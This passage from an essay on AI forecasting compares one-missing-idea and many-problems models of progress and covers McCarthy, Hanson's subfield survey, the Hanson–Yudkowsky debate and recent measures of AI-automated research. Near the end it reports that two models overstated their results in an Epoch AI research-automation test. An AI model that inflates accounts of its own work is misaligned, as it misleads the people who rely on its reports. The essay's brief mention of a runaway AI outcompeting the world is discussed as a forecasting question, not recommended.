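The evidence goes against the uniformity claim, at least as a description of trained language models. Their design is uniform, but training produces many mechanisms that do different jobs. A trained model may even have something like the managers Minsky wanted. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. The scruffies described the finished system rather well, but they were wrong to think that people would have to assemble it.

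The evidence on intelligibility is mixed. People can derive what the clock network will do from a few lines of trigonometry. They can often find out which parts of a language model contributed to an answer after it is given, and they can describe many of the model's parts in plain words. But those descriptions don't yet let anyone predict how well the model will do on an unfamiliar question. Minsky expected opacity to stop networks from learning, but so far it has mainly limited how well people understand what the networks learned.

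This evidence doesn't settle whether a single formal method is enough for general intelligence, because a network's tidiness is a poor guide to how much it can do. Language models have solved open problems in mathematics even though they do sums with overlapping partial rules, while the clock network, which has a more elegant mechanism, can only do addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

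A sceptic could object that a bag of heuristics is what one would expect from a system that has learned the patterns in its training data and will fail outside them. Developers would then have to supply new data for every new kind of task, and the neats would be wrong. The objection is reasonable, since the models in the 2024 study made mistakes that a proper algorithm would not. Researchers can test it by giving models new kinds of task. Counting the mechanisms inside a model cannot settle it, because many partial rules may together cover a subject that a single algorithm misses.

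## What each view implies for forecasts

If developers have to supply something new for every kind of task, general intelligence will arrive when they have done so for the last kind, whereas if only one idea is missing, it will arrive when somebody has that idea. A small model with invented numbers shows how the two forecasts differ and how easily they can give the same date.

### One idea or a hundred problems

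If one idea is missing and researchers have the same chance of finding it each year, with an average wait of 10 years, the chance that they are still looking after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/10). The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is also 10 years, so the forecast is very vague. Researchers have about a 10% chance of success in the first year and a 5% chance of still looking after 30 years.

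Now suppose that there are 100 independent problems, that each takes 10 years on average in the same way, and that people work on all of them from the start. With 100 problems open, somebody solves one about every five weeks. With ten open, the average gap is a year, and the last problem takes 10 years by itself. Adding up the gaps gives the average time until the last one falls:

10 × (1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 52 years

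The spread is 10 × √(1/100² + 1/99² + … + 1/2² + 1), or about 13 years. This forecast is much later than the first but much more precise relative to its length. The chance of solving everything within 30 years is 0.6%.

| Problems solved | Average time from the start |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7 years |
| 90 | 23 years |
| 99 | 42 years |
| 100 | 52 years |

After seven years, half the problems in this field are solved, but solving the rest takes another 45 years on average, not the seven an observer might expect. Fifty solved problems may, however, be enough to build AI that helps with the others. If research then goes ten times as fast, the 45 years become 4.5 and the total is about 11. A scruffy who expects this help can therefore forecast nearly the same date as a neat who is waiting for one idea.

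### Which assumptions fail

The least realistic assumption is that the problems are independent. Translation, speech recognition and answering questions about a text were separate fields with separate methods, but transformers improved all three within a few years. If the 100 problems come in ten groups of ten, and one solution solves a whole group, the average falls from 52 years to 29.

Another doubtful assumption in the model is that a problem is no closer to a solution after nine years of work than it was at the start. That may be true of problems that need a flash of insight, but most engineering progress accumulates. If each problem took exactly 10 years, all 100 would be solved in year 10. The long wait in the model comes from a few problems on which researchers are unlucky, and the length of the list matters surprisingly little. A list of 1,000 problems takes 75 years, while making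 just one of the original 100 take an average of 50 years instead of 10 raises the total to about 70.

The model also assumes there are enough researchers to work on every problem at once. With only ten teams, each working on one problem at a time, the average is 119 years.

A forecast of this kind depends heavily on what AI can't yet do. The total is 11 years only if AI speeds up work on all 50 remaining problems tenfold. If it speeds up 45 of them but doesn't help with the other five, those five take another 23 years on average and the total is about 30 years.

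Some neats think that no idea is missing and the present method only needs more resources, so they forecast by extrapolation. Genewein and colleagues combine three yearly gains into a growth rate for "effective compute": 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms. The product is about 11, rounded down to 10. At that rate, a system that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute is three years away, and one that needs a billion times as much is nine years away. A millionfold error in the requirement therefore moves the date by only six years. If spending stops growing, the two waits become about five and 14 years. Growth this fast explains why people who believe in the present method tend to give near dates with some confidence. The arithmetic is sound, but it can't show that more effective compute is enough, and Genewein's team allows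 that the current approach may reach its limits by the end of the decade.

### McCarthy's missing Einstein

Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec as saying that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. McCarthy later refused to give a date. Many of his contemporaries had been just as hopeful at the start, partly because they thought that understanding how to play great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. Chess programs later beat every human player, but they did little to help their makers achieve anything else.

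By 1978 McCarthy was more cautious. In a draft for *Collier's Encyclopedia*, he wrote that no existing program had a general view of the world and of actions and events, and that human-level intelligence would remain far off until there was a breakthrough in this area. His best-known remark on the subject was that success would take "1.7 Einsteins", a couple of Maxwells, five Faradays and three-tenths of the Manhattan Project's funding. Guillén Torres dates the remark to the same year in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*.

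McCarthy explained what he meant more fully in a 1984 interview. He said that AI might be solved through brilliance, "so that all we lack is one Einstein", but he thought it more likely that AI was a difficult science like genetics, where about a century passed between Mendel's experiments and the structure of DNA (Johnson, 1984, *Thinking About Thinking*). *The State of the Art* (Johnson, 1984), a book chapter based on the same conversation, reports that he expected it to take "perhaps decades or a century".

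In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) answered the question of when general intelligence would arrive with "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." This is close to the range the one-idea model gives. If the average wait for a single idea is 130 years, there is a 90% chance that it will take between 7 and 390 years. McCarthy (2007) explained that most researchers thought fundamental new ideas were needed, and therefore nobody could predict the date. He added that a few people expected to succeed by writing large numbers of programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts. Lenat, who belonged to that group, gave dates for Cyc and missed them.

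McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years is almost impossible to get wrong, so his reasons are a better test of his judgement. In the 2004 slides he asked whether more of the same would be enough, such as computers 1,000 times as fast, more axioms in Cyc or bigger neural nets, and answered "No." He was right about Cyc but largely wrong about neural networks, since much bigger networks on much faster machines have done most of what he thought needed a breakthrough, including learning a great deal by reading. Those networks also needed some new ideas, above all the transformer, which partly supports his answer. He also believed that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for intelligence if people knew how to program them. Nobody has come close to showing this, and nearly all the progress since has used far more computation.

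### Progress one subfield at a time

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, tried to avoid guesses about breakthroughs altogether. From 2012 he asked experts who had spent twenty years in a subfield how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human ability. They were to judge the field as people had conceived of it at the start, so that they didn't count only the parts that had gone well. In Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, the answers include these:

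| Expert | Subfield | Progress in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie | Natural language | 20% |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% |
| Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Less than 1% |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint solving | Past human level before the period began |

Hanson inferred that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, calculated that a field covering 10% of the distance to human-level AI every twenty years would need 200 years to cover all of it.

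The low numbers were reasonable descriptions of what AI could do. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at a 2012 conference was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something important in the video.

The answers about language have failed badly as forecasts. Cardie's figure implied another 80 years. In 2016 Henry Kautz put language at 10%, which implied another 180 years. Within about ten years of Kautz's answer, language models could translate, summarise and answer questions about almost any text, and could write the programs that researchers in other subfields needed. The answers about robotics are harder to score and may prove more accurate.

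Hanson's method went wrong by treating each subfield's past speed as a guide to its future. That is reasonable if every field advances through its own accumulated tricks, but not if an outside method can take over several fields at once. His own data already contained a warning. Nobody he asked before 2014 had noticed any acceleration. Of the six people who commented on it from 2014 onwards, four said their field had sped up, and three of those placed the change within the previous few years, when deep learning was spreading through AI.

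Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed another problem. When researchers gave a date for human-level AI directly, they typically said thirty or forty years, which is hard to reconcile with progress of 5% or 10% in the past twenty. She suggested, among other explanations, that Hanson's small sample happened to include slow subfields or people who were hard to impress. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) points out that turning the answers into a date also requires assuming that human-level AI arrives when the typical subfield gets there. In the model with 100 problems, the typical one is solved after seven years and the last after 52, so a scruffy should expect that assumption to give far too early a date. The forecast for language from Hanson's survey was still far too late, because the speeds changed.

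### A few large insights or many small ones

Hanson also debated the number of missing ideas at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, beginning on their shared blog in 2008. In his 2011 summary, *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson says the main question is how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. If a few large ones remain, the first team to build one into a program might get an AI that finds the next one faster than everybody else combined. That AI could go from knowing almost nothing to outcompeting the rest of the world within weeks. If the insights are small and numerous, no team can get that far ahead.

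Yudkowsky's best argument was that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet people run the planet and can do science, so some modest change in design must have had enormous effects. Hanson replied that the change mainly let people accumulate knowledge through culture, with the help of language and free hands, and that this knowledge accounts for most of what people can do. He added that economists who study innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements. He also cited Lenat's conclusion from EURISKO that an AI's main obstacle was how little it knew. Cyc still learned slowly, which Hanson thought might be because it didn't have enough content yet.

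In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky new evidence. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by MIRI, the research institute he had co-founded, he stressed that the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Such accumulated knowledge was supposed to make rapid progress impossible. He admitted that he would not have predicted such fast progress in Go either, and would have lost money betting against it. Hanson answered that computer science had long had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that a system as broad as the world economy would still need complicated combinations of tools.

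Since then, the evidence has favoured Yudkowsky on design. A few general ideas now serve text, images, speech and mathematics, and no company assembled its models from modules bought from hundreds of specialised suppliers, as Hanson's picture suggested they would. The evidence has favoured Hanson on content and computation. In 2011 he wrote that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", which is a good description of how language models got theirs. They learned from accumulated human culture, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without it. Several companies also have models of similar ability, and none has left the others behind within weeks.

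Hanson and Yudkowsky both assumed that the more content a general intelligence needed, the more ideas it would take to build. The content turned out to be as vast as Hanson said, but one training procedure could absorb most of it. A forecaster who fully accepted Hanson's view in 2011 would have been badly surprised by how little separate engineering each subject needed, and one who fully accepted Yudkowsky's by how much hardware and data the general method needed before it worked.

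### What researchers expect now

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report by its presidential panel on the future of the field (AAAI (2025)). In the panel's survey of researchers, 76% of those who answered thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield general intelligence. According to The Decoder, 60% thought that human-like reasoning would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic. Van der Weij notes that 67% of the 475 respondents worked at universities and 19% at companies.

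The question was about scaling, which McCarthy called "more of the same" in 2004, and most respondents gave the same answer he did. That doesn't make them scruffies, because the survey's headline figure doesn't distinguish respondents who might think one new idea is missing from those who might think fifty are. The figure isn't a forecast of a late date either, since someone may consider current methods insufficient and still expect the missing part next year. The respondents also answered before general models reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, and long before those models solved open research problems. Some would probably answer differently today, although success in mathematics leaves room for doubt about other subjects.

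People who run the leading laboratories expect general intelligence much sooner. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer". He sets a high bar for general intelligence, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

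Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65% (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026). Such a forecast is hard to reconcile with a long list of separate problems. In the toy model, a 65% chance of solving 100 problems in the remaining 13 months would require each of them to take less than 11 weeks on average. Legg must therefore think that very little is missing, or that whatever is missing will be solved together. Both men have seen models that outsiders haven't, which is a reason to take them seriously, but they also work for a company whose value depends on the method they are judging.

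In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what it can do. A hospital with a very accurate diagnostic model, for example, still has to decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes. If they are right, even a correct forecast of when general intelligence arrives would be little help in predicting when it will transform medicine or law. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. That makes it risky to extrapolate from benchmarks to open-ended tasks, because benchmarks need verifiable answers.

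### Can AI do the scattered work itself?

The toy model's total fell from 52 years to 11 because AI took over much of the research. Something like this has begun at OpenAI, which reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents had put in less time than people as recently as June. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. Some internal teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents dealt with most of them.

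Tripling agent time does not necessarily triple the amount of research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the researchers' compute had also grown substantially, which makes it hard to tell how many of the extra experiments were due to agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

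*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) measures this more directly. In October, OpenAI's agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied widely by type of task. It was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

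It is possible to work out roughly how much such figures could speed up research. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 0.46, research goes about 1.9 times as fast. The tenfold speed-up in the toy model needs *f* to reach 0.9. The real gain from the October figure is probably smaller than 1.9, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results, though agents also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. The formula also explains why Help Net Security mentions the tasks that are difficult to automate. As agents take over the rest, these tasks make up more of researchers' work and eventually limit how fast research can go.

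METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, is now up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, models will reach a working month of 167 hours in nine or ten months, and a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028.

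This is the neat way to forecast, because it treats progress on measured tasks as evidence about unmeasured ones. METR's tasks are mostly software, and those behind the 27-hour figure have checkable answers. METR also reports improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which counts against the trend being confined to tasks that computers can mark. But a 50% success rate is a low standard for long projects. A project of ten tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success and no retries, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

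Inventing a new method has so far been harder for AI than doing the work around one. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

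This was one small test, and models improve so quickly that its result may soon be out of date. AI can have original ideas: a Claude model found the core of the new 3-SAT algorithm without human input. The two results most likely differ because an algorithm comes with a proof, which a model can check repeatedly while it works. Testing a new training method takes slow, expensive and noisy experiments, and a model that misjudges the outcome isn't corrected immediately.

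For now, then, AI helps most with the work that scruffies expect to be plentiful, which is many separate pieces of engineering, each with a recognisable result. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models already help to make better training data for their successors, which is some of the most scattered work. If the missing piece is instead one deep idea about learning, Epoch AI's test gives less reason to expect AI to supply it soon. And if good answers to the last few problems are hard to tell from bad ones, those problems could be the five in the toy model that AI doesn't speed up.
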